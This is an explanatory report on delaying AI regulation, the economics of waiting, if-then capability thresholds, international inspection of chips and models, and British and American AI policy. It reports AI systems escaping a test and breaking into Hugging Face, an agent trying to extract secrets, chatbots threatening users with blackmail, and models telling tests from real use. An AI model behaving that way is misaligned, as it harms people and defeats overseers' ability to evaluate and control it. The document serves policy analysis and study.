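# Wait-and-see AI regulation and the case for international AI inspection

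## What waiting, regulation and inspection mean

Under wait-and-see regulation, a government postpones binding rules on artificial intelligence (AI) until the risks, the evidence or the experience of other countries become clearer. Most governments have chosen some version of this approach, relying on existing laws, promises from AI companies, or new laws whose duties start late. Meanwhile, scientists, heads of AI companies and some national leaders have warned that advanced AI could escape human control, and have called for an international body that can check what AI developers do.

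Waiting to regulate AI can be compatible with supporting international inspection. A government that waits for evidence needs some way to get it, and outsiders see little of how the leading companies build and test their models. Inspection could help both countries that want rules now and those still deciding whether they need them.

### Frontier AI, existential risk and loss of control

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) contrasts general-purpose models, which can write text, produce computer code and analyse images, with narrow ones, which do a single job such as playing chess. The report is a scientific assessment with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, and many governments use its vocabulary. A model is the trained program itself, while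 a system also includes what surrounds the model, such as a chat window, filters and web access. ChatGPT is a system, and the models inside it change from year to year.

The frontier is awkward to define in law because it keeps moving. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, reports on its page *AI chips* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A rule that named a fixed amount of computing power would soon cover models that nobody considers advanced.

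An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The term also covers causes other than AI, such as an engineered pandemic. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot stop or correct them. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. They mention a chatbot that told a user it could blackmail and expose him, which nobody had intended but which falls well short of their definition. Not every loss of control would be an existential catastrophe, since the scenarios researchers describe vary widely in severity. Some experts think the worst of them could end in extinction, while others find that implausible.

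### From chips to a released model

A frontier model begins with AI chips, which are processors specialised for training or running AI models. The best-known kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), originally designed for computer graphics. Compute is the computing power that chips supply, often measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are elementary calculations such as multiplying two numbers. Operators install the chips by the thousand in data centres. Rules could apply as early as this hardware stage. A government could require chip makers to report their sales or data-centre owners to register their sites, and inspectors could visit the sites to count the chips.

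Companies that build AI models often do not own the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent it from firms such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A duty to declare chips may therefore fall on one company and a duty to test models on another.

Next, developers collect and clean the training data, most of it from the internet. They can remove dangerous knowledge and other material at this stage, and a rule could require them to. During pre-training, which follows, the model processes billions or trillions of examples and gradually adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output. Bengio and colleagues report that pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. That scale makes it a natural target for oversight. *Verifying International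 Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, limits its proposals to activities that use thousands of high-end chips for several months, partly so that inspectors can leave smaller users alone.

Pre-training yields a base model, which developers then refine in post-training by training it further on selected examples and rewarding the answers they want. Post-training needs less compute and more human labour than pre-training. Since early 2025, a growing share of capability gains has come from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when they answer. A rule that covered only pre-training would miss part of what makes a model powerful.

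Between rounds of post-training, developers run evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI model can do and how it behaves. An evaluation might test whether the model can find weaknesses in software or whether it gives false answers about its own actions. The companies conduct most of these tests themselves. Some countries also have a public body that tests advanced models, called an AI security institute or, in Singapore and some other countries, an AI safety institute. A rule could require evaluations before release or, as Baker and colleagues suggest, at regular intervals during training. It could also forbid further development while the results show a risk that nobody knows how to manage.

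Companies may use a model internally well before they release it, and outsiders can see very little of that use, so a rule that applies only on the day of release can come too late. The type of release also affects when inspection is useful. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights on machines it controls and sells access. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and the developer cannot recall them, so an inspection must happen before publication to be useful. Developers can still correct closed models after release, and they keep adjusting them, so the version in use a year later may differ from the one that evaluators tested. Incident reports and repeat tests are needed to track these changes.

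An inspector cannot tell from the chips alone which of these stages they are being used for. The chips' workload is what they are running, such as training for a new model or answers to users' requests. Epoch AI estimates from reported figures that OpenAI used about half its compute in 2025 for research and training and about half for serving users. It also estimates that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to frontier developers. An inspector who finds a hall full of AI chips therefore learns little more than that somebody could train a frontier model there.

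### Binding rules and softer ones

A binding rule is a legal duty that an authority can enforce with penalties or orders. The European Union's AI Act contains several, including prohibitions on certain AI practices that have applied since February 2025. Under Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025, companies are expected to cooperate with government policy on AI but face no fine for refusing, so the act is law but not a binding rule in this sense.

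Guidelines are advice from a public body. In 2023 the G7 governments agreed 11 guiding principles and a code of conduct that call on developers of advanced AI to identify risks, report incidents and secure their systems (summarised for the International Bar Association in Mulrenan, 2026, *Setting the standards for AI*). A voluntary commitment comes from the company itself. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks, which set out what each company will do if its models reach certain dangerous capabilities. Such a framework can be more specific than any guideline, but the company can change it.

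The categories overlap in practice. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models is voluntary, but signing it gives a developer an accepted way to show that it meets the AI Act, which binds everyone in the EU market.

### Three kinds of waiting

The simplest way to wait is to pass no new law. The United States Congress had enacted no comprehensive AI law by early 2026, according to the University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*. Britain has left AI regulation to its existing regulators for data, communications and competition, which apply five general principles in their own sectors. AI companies in both countries must still obey the laws that apply to everyone else, and American states have passed AI laws of their own.

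A government can also pass a law and delay enforcing it. The AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025, but enforcement began a year later, on 2 August 2026.

A law can also be in place while its duties are postponed. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving them to December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and to August 2028 for AI built into certain products, and the change became law in July 2026. Unlike the developer in the previous case, a company that does nothing during the delay breaks no rule.

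Whether a country is waiting also depends on what is being regulated. China took a comprehensive AI law off its legislative agenda for 2025, but it has binding rules for particular uses of AI and requires labels on AI-generated content, so it could be described as either waiting or regulating early. The useful test for frontier AI is whether developers of the most capable models have a duty today and whether anyone can make them comply.

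### Declaration, inspection and verification

Verification is the whole process of judging whether a party keeps an agreement. It can draw on declarations, inspections, technical measurements and intelligence. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe its tools as giving one party greater confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. No method they or others propose offers certainty. Engineers also use "verification" to mean assessing whether a system works as specified, as in the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). That question arises even where no treaty exists.

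A declaration is a party's own statement of its facilities, chips or activities. Inspection is direct examination of a site, machine, record or model by someone other than its operator. Suppose a country that has joined an agreement declares a data centre with 20,000 AI chips and states that they only answer users' requests. Inspectors can confirm the number of chips by visiting the site and counting them. Checking what the chips are used for takes other methods, such as measuring power use or examining the data that pass between chips. If the agreement also requires tests of any model trained in the country, somebody has to evaluate the model itself.

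Now suppose they count 26,000. The surplus may be a delivery that arrived after the paperwork, or a concealed training project. The inspectors report what they found, and the members of the agreement then judge compliance. They consider the count alongside the country's explanation and whatever else they know, including signs of an undeclared second data centre. Baker and colleagues treat checking that declared activities obey the rules and checking that no undeclared ones exist as separate tasks. Even a perfect count at the first site doesn't show that there is no undeclared activity elsewhere. If a country refuses entry, Baker and colleagues note that the members could presume a violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation.

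Penalties are a separate step from inspection, and inspectors need not impose them. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, refers apparent breaches to states and leaves enforcement to them. Verifying compliance also does not make a badly chosen rule effective. A model could be dangerous even if inspectors established beyond doubt that it used less compute than the rule permitted.

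Much of the technology for checking workloads does not yet exist in a form that rival states would trust. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access, such as visits to data centres, can often replace it. That makes the political question of who may enter a building more pressing than it would be if sensors were enough.

### Where the developers and the chips are

Frontier development is concentrated in two countries, and one company makes most of the advanced chips. The five top developers whose compute Epoch AI estimates (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI) all belong to American companies. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, counting the chips China makes itself. TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford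 HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), while Epoch AI expects China's Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute in 2026 as the American designer Nvidia. An international rule would therefore need the consent of few parties, and inspectors could start counting chips close to where they are made. But an agreement without the United States would miss most of the frontier, and one without China would leave out the rival that the US government worries about most. Sönke Lund, a lawyer whom Mulrenan interviewed, makes a similar point about EU law: its reach stays limited while those two countries follow their own approaches, however many smaller ones copy it. The smaller countries include the middle powers, which have economic and diplomatic weight but do not lead frontier AI development. They may still have data centres to inspect, because a company based in one country can build them in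 another, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out.

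## The reasons for waiting, and when they fail

Governments can have good reasons to postpone binding rules on frontier AI. Whether waiting is better depends on how much harm could occur in the meantime, how much they would learn, and whether they could still act afterwards.

### The arguments for delay

An early rule may target the wrong thing. A law drafted in 2023, for example, might reasonably have covered only pre-training and so missed the later gains from post-training. Such mistakes can last, because companies organise their compliance around a rule and officials get used to enforcing it. A government that waits can base its rule on how the technology has developed.

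Regulators may also lack the expertise to enforce a rule. Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, point out in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that much of the best information about AI progress stays inside the companies. In mid-2025, as the EU prepared to apply more of its AI Act, the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) reported that core technical standards were still in draft and that several member states had not appointed their regulators. Companies cannot follow unfinished standards, and a rule that nobody enforces mostly burdens the firms that would have behaved well anyway.

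Existing law may be enough. Fraud committed with a chatbot is still fraud, and courts can apply familiar principles to new facts. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, who wants governments to keep the existing rules until they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger AI adds to what older computer systems already make possible. His argument is more convincing for fraud than for catastrophes, since courts usually act after the harm and no company could compensate the victims of a large enough disaster.

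Compliance costs can fall hardest on small firms. If every developer had to spend $1 million a year on documentation, that would be 10% of revenue for a firm with $10 million in revenue and 0.001% for a firm with $100 billion. CEPA reports that EU officials worry about overburdening small firms with regulation, but it gives no figures. In rules for frontier AI, lawmakers can avoid most of this problem by exempting developers that use less than a set amount of compute.

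Finally, a country that regulates alone may lose investment to its rivals. Developers could build the same models elsewhere, so the stricter country would lose industry without reducing its risk. There is some evidence that legal risk discourages innovation. The economists Galasso and Luo found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability. But postponing a rule also leaves companies unsure what the law will be. The argument would be much weaker if the main rivals accepted the same rules.

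### Collingridge's dilemma and the value of waiting

David Collingridge of Aston University in Britain described the problem of timing in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, society can easily change its course but cannot yet predict its effects. By the time the effects are clear, people and companies depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Because of this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, early and late action both have drawbacks, but the dilemma does not determine when a government should act.

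Economists have tried to put a value on waiting. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop a natural area when the development can't be undone. A planner who leaves the area alone can still build later. If the planner expects to learn more about what the area is worth in its natural state, waiting has an extra value, called quasi-option value. The OECD defines this as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

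The theory can support either side of the AI debate, because it favours postponing any step that would be hard to undo, whether that is a rule or the technology. The OECD notes that the costs of a policy can be irreversible too. In Arrow and Fisher's case, however, the irreversible step was developing the land, so their argument supported delaying development.

### A worked example

Suppose a government is considering a rule to guard against a possible danger. The rule costs *K*, including the burden on companies and any benefits the public loses. The danger is real with probability *p*. The government can adopt the rule now, or wait to find out whether the danger is real and adopt the rule only if it is. If the danger is real and the government waits, the danger causes a loss *L* during the delay with probability *h*.

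Acting now costs *K*. Waiting costs *phL* + *pK*, which is the expected loss during the delay plus the cost of the rule in the cases where the government turns out to need it. Waiting is therefore cheaper when

*phL* < (1 − *p*)*K*.

The right-hand side is the expected saving from not adopting an unnecessary rule. Suppose *K* is $10 billion, *p* is 0.1 and *h* is 0.2. The expected saving is then $9 billion and the expected loss is 0.02*L*, so the two are equal when *L* is $450 billion. With a 2% chance of the danger striking during the delay, acting now is cheaper only if the loss would be more than 45 times the cost of the rule.

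*On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) separates the value of learning from the net value of waiting. In this example, learning is worth 9 to a government that waits, if it would otherwise adopt the rule after the delay without new information. The net value of waiting is 9 minus the expected loss. If *L* is 200, the expected loss is 4, so waiting saves 5.

The example assumes that the rule works perfectly, that waiting reveals the truth, and that the government can adopt the same rule later at the same price. The table shows what happens when one of the numbers or assumptions changes. In each case, waiting is cheaper only if the possible loss is below the figure in the right-hand column.

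| Change to the example | Break-even loss |
|---|---|
| None | 450 |
| The danger is real with probability 0.01 | 4,950 |
| The danger is real with probability 0.5 | 50 |
| The rule prevents only half of the loss | 900 |
| Waiting has an even chance of revealing the truth; otherwise the government adopts the rule anyway | 225 |
| The rule costs three times as much later | 350 |
| The rule has an even chance of failing to pass later, which leaves the danger unchecked for a second period | about 317 |
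| If the danger is not real, the government can repeal an early rule and recover 80% of its cost | 90 |

A rule that works badly strengthens the case for waiting, so the worry about targeting the wrong thing is serious. An early rule weakens that case if it is easy to repeal.

### When waiting stops paying

Irreversible harm changes the result by making *L* larger. Suppose the danger, if it strikes, causes losses of 20 a year. If society repairs the damage in three years, the total loss is 60 and waiting is clearly better. If the damage is permanent and the government discounts future losses at 4% a year, the total is 500 and the government should have acted. Human extinction would be a far larger loss, so even very small probabilities would favour acting now. This is also a weakness of the calculation, because a large enough *L* would justify almost any rule against almost any imaginable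 threat. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University, whom Casper and colleagues quote, object that there are no past data for estimating the probability of a catastrophe from human-level AI.

Waiting also loses value if the government may be unable to act later. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a paper on how firms adopt AI, repeats a warning from earlier research that a postponed decision is an option in the economist's sense only if the decision-maker has a credible right to act later, a limit on the possible loss, and a real decision still to make. A government may have none of these. While it waits, the industry gains money and influence, and voters come to rely on its products. If the delay raised the cost of the rule tenfold, to 100, waiting would never be worthwhile in the example, however small the possible loss.

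The length of the delay also matters. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that, where failures can spread from one connected system to another, the harms of delay often multiply, while the burdens of acting early only add up. For instance, a fault in an AI system that runs part of a power grid could damage other systems that depend on electricity. The argument is about connected systems in general and doesn't measure AI risk, but it suggests that a second year of waiting could do far more harm than the first.

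The weakest assumption behind waiting is that it will show whether the danger is real. Suppose the only evidence is whether a disaster happens, and a real danger has an 80% chance of causing none during the delay. If none happens, the probability that the danger is real falls only from 10% to about 8%.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) build an economic model of this slow kind of learning in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. In their model, a new technology raises growth but may turn out to be harmful, and some industries that have adopted it cannot switch back. Society becomes more confident that the technology is safe with each year that passes without a disaster. It is best to adopt the technology slowly at first and speed up once a disaster looks unlikely. If the possible damage is large, faster technological growth eventually calls for slower adoption, because a more capable technology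 does more harm when it goes wrong. Companies left to themselves adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the damage.

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns at the same rate however widely it uses the technology. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) relax that assumption in *Technology Speed Limits* by separating learning by waiting from learning by doing. In learning by doing, developers find out what a technology does by scaling it up. A government that postpones its rules while companies keep scaling is relying on both kinds of learning, and the public bears part of the risk. The economist Joshua Gans, in Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, prefers small-scale experiments to a pause, so that people can discover harms while they can still limit the damage.

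Climate economists face a similar choice. In a stylised exercise in *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), waiting can be best when scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but early action is better when learning is slow and a tipping point may be close. Frontier AI looks more like the second case because its capabilities are growing quickly and evidence about its worst risks is hard to get.

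### How much evidence should come first

AI systems improve rapidly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts too early may entrench measures that do not work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". Their assessment deliberately recommends no policy, so people on both sides can cite it.

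One response is to demand strong evidence before strong rules. In a passage of *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024) that Casper and colleagues quote, Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal" policy, the evidence for the risks should meet a high standard. This is reasonable if such policy is costly and hard to reverse, as the worked example shows. The group still called for a registry, evaluations and incident reporting, and several of its members have since urged governments to encourage testing before release and to protect outside researchers from legal action.

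Casper and colleagues reply that the existing evidence is biased, partly because companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users, and Microsoft never published a report explaining why. Harms that have already happened are also easier to study than ones that have not. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded on the tenth, and that record was part of the reason engineers neglected safety warnings.

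They add that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more research to delay regulation. This history is a good reason to ask who benefits from a demand for evidence, but it does not show that the demand is wrong. Researchers with no stake in AI companies also disagree about the worst risks.

The more useful part of the reply distinguishes substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a duty to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can justify postponing a substantive rule, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence. Their list of 15 measures includes registering frontier models, commissioning independent risk assessments, documenting compute use,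 reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. Companies have a legal motive not to record such information voluntarily, since an internal memo about a danger can later help a plaintiff in court.

The worked example supports this argument even for a government that intends to wait. If waiting has only an even chance of revealing the truth, a reporting duty that was certain to reveal it would be worth up to 4.5, almost half the cost of the full rule. Real reporting duties would do less than that, but they would also cost less than a ban. Critics worry that reporting duties lead to heavier regulation. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is the purpose of collecting it. They also call the burden light because large developers have already promised to do much of the work. This is less convincing, because a company can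 withdraw a promise when it becomes expensive.

Some lawyers would shift the burden of proof further. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty does not excuse a failure to prevent serious harm. The paper treats existential risk from AI as a threat whose existence scientists dispute, and concludes that such a threat could, in theory, require precautionary regulation. Deciding how strict that regulation should be would still depend on the kind of estimates that Narayanan and Kapoor reject.

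### Rules that wait for a threshold

A government can also decide in advance what evidence would trigger a rule. Holden Karnofsky explains this approach in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Under an if-then commitment, if a model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place, and must delay its work if they are not ready. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, the developer would have to prevent users from getting that help and protect the model's weights from theft. In a companion paper, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky suggests six capabilities as possible triggers.

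If-then commitments appeal to people with very different expectations. Those who think a dangerous capability is close expect strong safeguards soon, while those who think it is far away expect to do little more than run evaluations. The news site Transformer noted that the policy "blueprint" proposed by Bommasani's group, which matches possible developments to planned responses, closely resembles an if-then commitment.

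The worked example shows that the case for a threshold rule depends heavily on the tests. Suppose that evaluations and preparation cost 1, and that the trigger fails to prevent half of the harm that would otherwise occur during the delay. A threshold rule then costs 2 + 0.01*L*, and it is the cheapest choice for any loss *L* between 100 and 800. If the trigger fails to prevent 90% of the harm, the threshold rule is never the cheapest choice, and the government would do better either to act now or to wait.

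Fast capability growth makes such failures more likely. According to Fist and colleagues, AI capabilities double about every seven months in software development and every five months in cybersecurity. At those rates, a legislature that took two years to pass a law after the first warning would face capabilities about 11 times greater in software and 28 times in cybersecurity. The threshold therefore has to be in law before a model reaches it. Fist and colleagues themselves favour thresholds for AI that automates AI research, and warn that their plan cannot be carried out unless the government prepares now.

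The Carnegie Endowment paper recommends a buffer, so that safeguards become mandatory when a model gets close to the dangerous capability, before it has reached it. A buffer of two doublings would last 10 to 14 months at the rates above. Safeguards may take longer than that to develop. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a rule that caps the monthly risk of catastrophe while delaying development by no more than a year. In the main scenario, without further safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the rule allows. The research would have to halve the danger almost six times, which takes at least 17.2 months even with all of the developer's compute devoted to safety.

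That scenario limits development to 30 months. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can meet both the cap and the deadline. These numbers come from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured how quickly safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe. Still, they show that a government can find it impossible to keep to a threshold if it sets one without knowing how long the safeguards will take.

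Evaluations may also give no clear answer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a 2026 post about its safety rules, describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. The company's models pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing does not prove that the risk is high. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported did not settle the question, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Bengio and colleagues also report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so evaluators could miss a dangerous capability before release.

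A company that judges its own thresholds has a reason to avoid finding that it has crossed them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the British research centre GovAI, reports that Anthropic gave this as one reason for rewriting its policy in February 2026. Crossing a threshold under the old version could have forced an expensive pause. Anthropic also argued that it would fall behind if it slowed down while its competitors did not, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* now presents capability thresholds as recommendations for the whole industry. A binding rule with outside assessors would reduce both problems, though it would not make an ambiguous test clearer.

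People can also move a threshold once they reach it. The forum post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* lists triggers that someone might have written in 2020, such as AI that behaves deceptively or escapes containment in a simple experiment, and argues that AI has since met them. These triggers were invented with hindsight, so they are weak evidence about what a real law would have done. But the example illustrates why a rule should state its trigger precisely and name someone other than the developer to judge whether it has been met.

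A regulator could avoid relying on a single trigger by using the adaptive speed limit that Koh and Sanguanmoo propose. It caps how far developers may scale up a technology in each period, and the regulator changes the cap as it learns more. They prove that, in their model, no other policy gives a better worst-case result when the regulator does not know what a developer has learned. The proof assumes that the regulator can see how far each developer has scaled and can stop it from going further, but few governments could do either today.

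## How governments relied on existing law and voluntary commitments

### Britain before 2026

In 2023 the British government set up a public body to test frontier models, but gave it no legal power to demand access to a model or stop a release. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the body, now called the AI Security Institute, in a speech on 26 October 2023, a week before he hosted an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. He said Britain would not rush to regulate, because his government believed in innovation and could not write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand. He also argued that AI companies should not be left to assess the safety of their own models. The institute was meant to let the state learn about the risks before deciding whether to legislate.

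Britain's reliance on existing regulators dates from the March 2023 white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, whose five principles cover safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and the right to contest a decision. This approach works best where AI does a job that a regulator already oversees, such as reading X-rays. It works poorly for frontier developers, because a general-purpose model belongs to no single sector and no regulator was responsible for checking how a company trained one. In February 2024 the government conceded that the most capable models would eventually need binding requirements. It planned to legislate once it understood the risks better and if voluntary measures proved inadequate, but it set no measurable criteria, so it was hard to tell when these conditions had been met.

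Labour won the July 2024 general election on a manifesto that promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as Hansen recalls in *Burnham, neoliberalism and AI*. That month's King's Speech, which set out the government's legislative plans, repeated the aim but named no bill. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said that a law making the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding would follow within a year, but no such law followed. Hansen, who criticises the policy from the left, writes that the government abandoned the pledge for much weaker arrangements in a "Regulating for Growth" bill. He adds that the agencies now responsible for AI deal with safety only once businesses and public services are using it, so they never reach the companies that design the models.

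### The Burnham government

In July 2026, the month Andy Burnham became prime minister, OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, wrote to the new AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, about the incident. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked what duties companies had to report such events and whether their voluntary commitments were still enough.

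Three days later, in *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament that the length of the cyber tasks frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. He said control of the systems had to advance with their capabilities, but he did not commit to a new law. In a letter to the Commons business committee on 23 September, Narayan (2026) wrote that the government was still examining how existing institutions and rules should respond and was keeping every option open. One option ministers were exploring was a set of powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks, according to *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026).

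At the Labour Party conference, Narayan gave a more surprising reason for having no frontier AI bill. He claimed that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, meaning AI that could surpass human control (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He said the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He therefore saw no need to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

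Lawyers disputed the claim about copyright. John Buyers of the law firm CMS told Breese that Narayan was overstating the position. A developer can lawfully train on material it owns or has licensed. If it uses other people's work without permission, the owners can sue, but the developer is unlikely to have committed a crime. Even a successful copyright claim would do little for safety, because the court would consider who owned the training data, which does not depend on whether the model is dangerous. The law also does little to restrict training abroad, where most frontier development happens. When the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in Britain, it dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place there.

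On 12 October the government announced a set of measures that came closer to regulation. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament that Britain could not rely solely on AI companies to assess and manage the risks of their own products, much as Sunak had argued three years earlier. He promised to plan how to respond to serious incidents involving AI agents, extend the government's use of AI to find flaws in its own software, and work on ways to verify developers' claims. He also said the government was considering how to strengthen the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then before the House of Lords. "We will legislate wherever necessary," he said in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), but the details were still to come.

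Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, noted in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI threats* that ministers would "consider" stronger protections and "explore" changes to the bill, but had announced no new regulatory power, timetable or obligation on AI developers. Even the duty to report incidents might fall only on the victims, such as hospitals and power companies, because the bill is mainly about the security of essential services and their suppliers. A hospital could report that an AI agent had entered its network, but it would usually know little about how the developer had trained or tested the agent.

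### What the cyber bill would add

A week later the government put forward an amendment on AI. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is meant to help the government understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. After consulting the industry, ministers would set the details in secondary legislation, which they make under powers that an act gives them.

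Commentators disagree about how far the new power would reach. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it as very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. Miller, in *Cyber security*, describes a narrower power to gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. Miller works for HelmGuard, which has a commercial interest in the subject, but an exchange he reports from the Commons debate in late November suggests the clause's scope is unclear. Onwurah asked the minister for an example of what the clause would cover, and the minister replied that he might have to write to her. Until ministers produce the secondary legislation, nobody can be sure whether the clause lets the government inspect developers or only investigate accidents.

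Even on the broad reading, the power would leave gaps. An agent at Miller's firm tried to obtain secrets from its live systems before the firm's defences stopped it. Because no incident resulted, he says, the bill would let the firm decide whether to report the attempt. Such near misses are among the least harmful sources of evidence for a waiting government, since they reveal a weakness before it does any damage.

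Some members of the House of Lords wanted the bill to do more. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* describes amendments from Lord Tarassenko to give the AI Security Institute statutory powers, and one from Lord Birt to create a single regulator for cyber resilience. Lord Birt objected that the bill covered only 12 sectors of national infrastructure and left out too much of the economy. The government rejected a single regulator.

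*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a committee of MPs, gives the fullest official list of gaps in Britain's AI regulation. It identifies ten, including the lack of statutory powers to access models and gaps in safety evidence before release, incident reporting, control of the models that companies use internally, and the power to stop a developer. Several of the measures needed to fill them would be process rules in Casper and colleagues' sense, so a government could adopt them and still postpone the harder decisions.

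On 30 November Burnham acknowledged that the existing approach might not always be enough as AI develops, according to *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (Cyprus Mail, 2026). In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he called for international agreement on four guardrails, including independent checks on how developers manage risks. He also set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The government had found another £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defences and protecting public services. The announcement did not mention a frontier AI bill. Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with evaluations.

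The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (2026) quotes Tom Ough of the website UnHerd, who attributed Burnham's new concern to a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions and a warning letter from the AI Security Institute. By early December 2026, Burnham, as prime minister, had said that AI was close to a dangerous tipping point, but the institute, which had more than 100 specialists, could test a frontier model only if the developer agreed.

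### The United States: promises and a repealed order

American policy also began with voluntary commitments. On 21 July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight of them to the Biden White House. They agreed, among other things, to test models before release with some help from outsiders, protect unreleased model weights, share information about risks, and publish the capabilities and limits of each significant new model. Nine more companies had joined by July 2024. The commitments were to last until regulations covering much the same issues came into force. No agency was responsible for enforcing them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that deceives the public about its conduct, but the commitments' loose wording would make such a case hard to prove.

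President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 added a binding element. It used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence, to make developers report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. They had to tell the government about the training, how they protected the weights and the results of their safety tests, but they did not need permission to train or release a model. Because the order relied on existing law, it was a test of how far a president could regulate AI without Congress.

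Biden's order was also easy to undo. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, so companies had followed its reporting rule for little more than a year. Three days later he signed another order that made American dominance in AI the aim of federal policy and required agencies to review what they had done under Biden's order.

Congress did not fill the gap. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) found in early September that members' attention was elsewhere, even as reports of escaped AI agents accumulated. The Senate was in recess until 14 September. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced a bill to ban superintelligence, but it had not passed.

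### Federal pressure on the states

The states moved sooner, and the federal government tried to stop them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision. In December 2025 Trump signed an order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered onerous. He argued that 50 different sets of rules would burden companies and weaken the country against its rivals. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, which only Congress or the courts can set aside.

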